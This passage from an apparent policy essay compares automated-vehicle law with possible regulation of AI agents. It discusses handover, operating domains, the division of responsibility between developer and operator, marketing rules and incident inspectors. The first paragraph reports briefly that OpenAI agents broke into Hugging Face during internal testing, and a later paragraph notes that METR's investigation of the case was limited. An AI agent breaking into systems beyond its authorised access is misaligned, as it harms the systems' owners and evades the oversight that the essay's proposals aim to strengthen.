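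Cars also stay on roads, which have maps, speed limits and police, whereas an agent with a browser and a payment card can reach much of the economy. Vehicle law can concentrate on public roads because a prototype on a closed track endangers few people. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in an internal test, so a rule that took effect only at public release would not yet have applied to them.

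The comparison with human performance is also weaker for AI agents than for automated vehicles. Drivers pass a standard examination, and insurers know roughly how often they crash per mile. General office work has no licence and no standard unit like the mile, so an agent's accident rate could look alarming per task but excellent per million tokens.

Handing control back to a person is also harder with an AI agent than with a car. A car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, so the driver has little time to react, but can see what is happening by looking up. Someone taking over from an agent may have to read thousands of actions first. A car stopped at the roadside is usually fairly safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database could leave the database unusable.

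### Legal devices that could carry over

Several parts of vehicle law would work for AI agents even without a general scale of autonomy. The most useful is probably the British division of responsibility. One company is responsible for whether the vehicle remains fit to drive itself, including after a software update, and a licensed operator is responsible for what happens on each journey. The same division would suit developers and operators of AI agents, with a named company required in each role, even if one company filled both.

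An authorisation could also set an operating domain for an agent, listing the computers, accounts and tools it may use and the most it may spend, instead of roads and weather. Ordinary access controls could enforce many of these limits, and a regulator could tell from the logs when an agent had exceeded them. The developer would still have to test for dangerous abilities that the agent never used. As with cars, the law could require the designer to specify a safe way for the agent to stop each kind of work.

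The marketing rules would be easy to copy. A law could reserve phrases such as "works unattended" for authorised agents and let the regulator use advertising as evidence of intended use. A company then couldn't tell customers that its agent runs alone for a week while telling the regulator that a person supervises every step. These rules would do little about models that only a company's own staff use, since the company doesn't advertise them.

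METR's dependence on the company limited its work on the Hugging Face case. Britain's plan for investigating incidents would avoid this problem. The Act provides for government inspectors who look for causes rather than blame. They could investigate near misses as well as crashes, demand records and, normally with a warrant, enter premises and seize equipment. Anyone who deliberately obstructed them could go to prison for up to two years.
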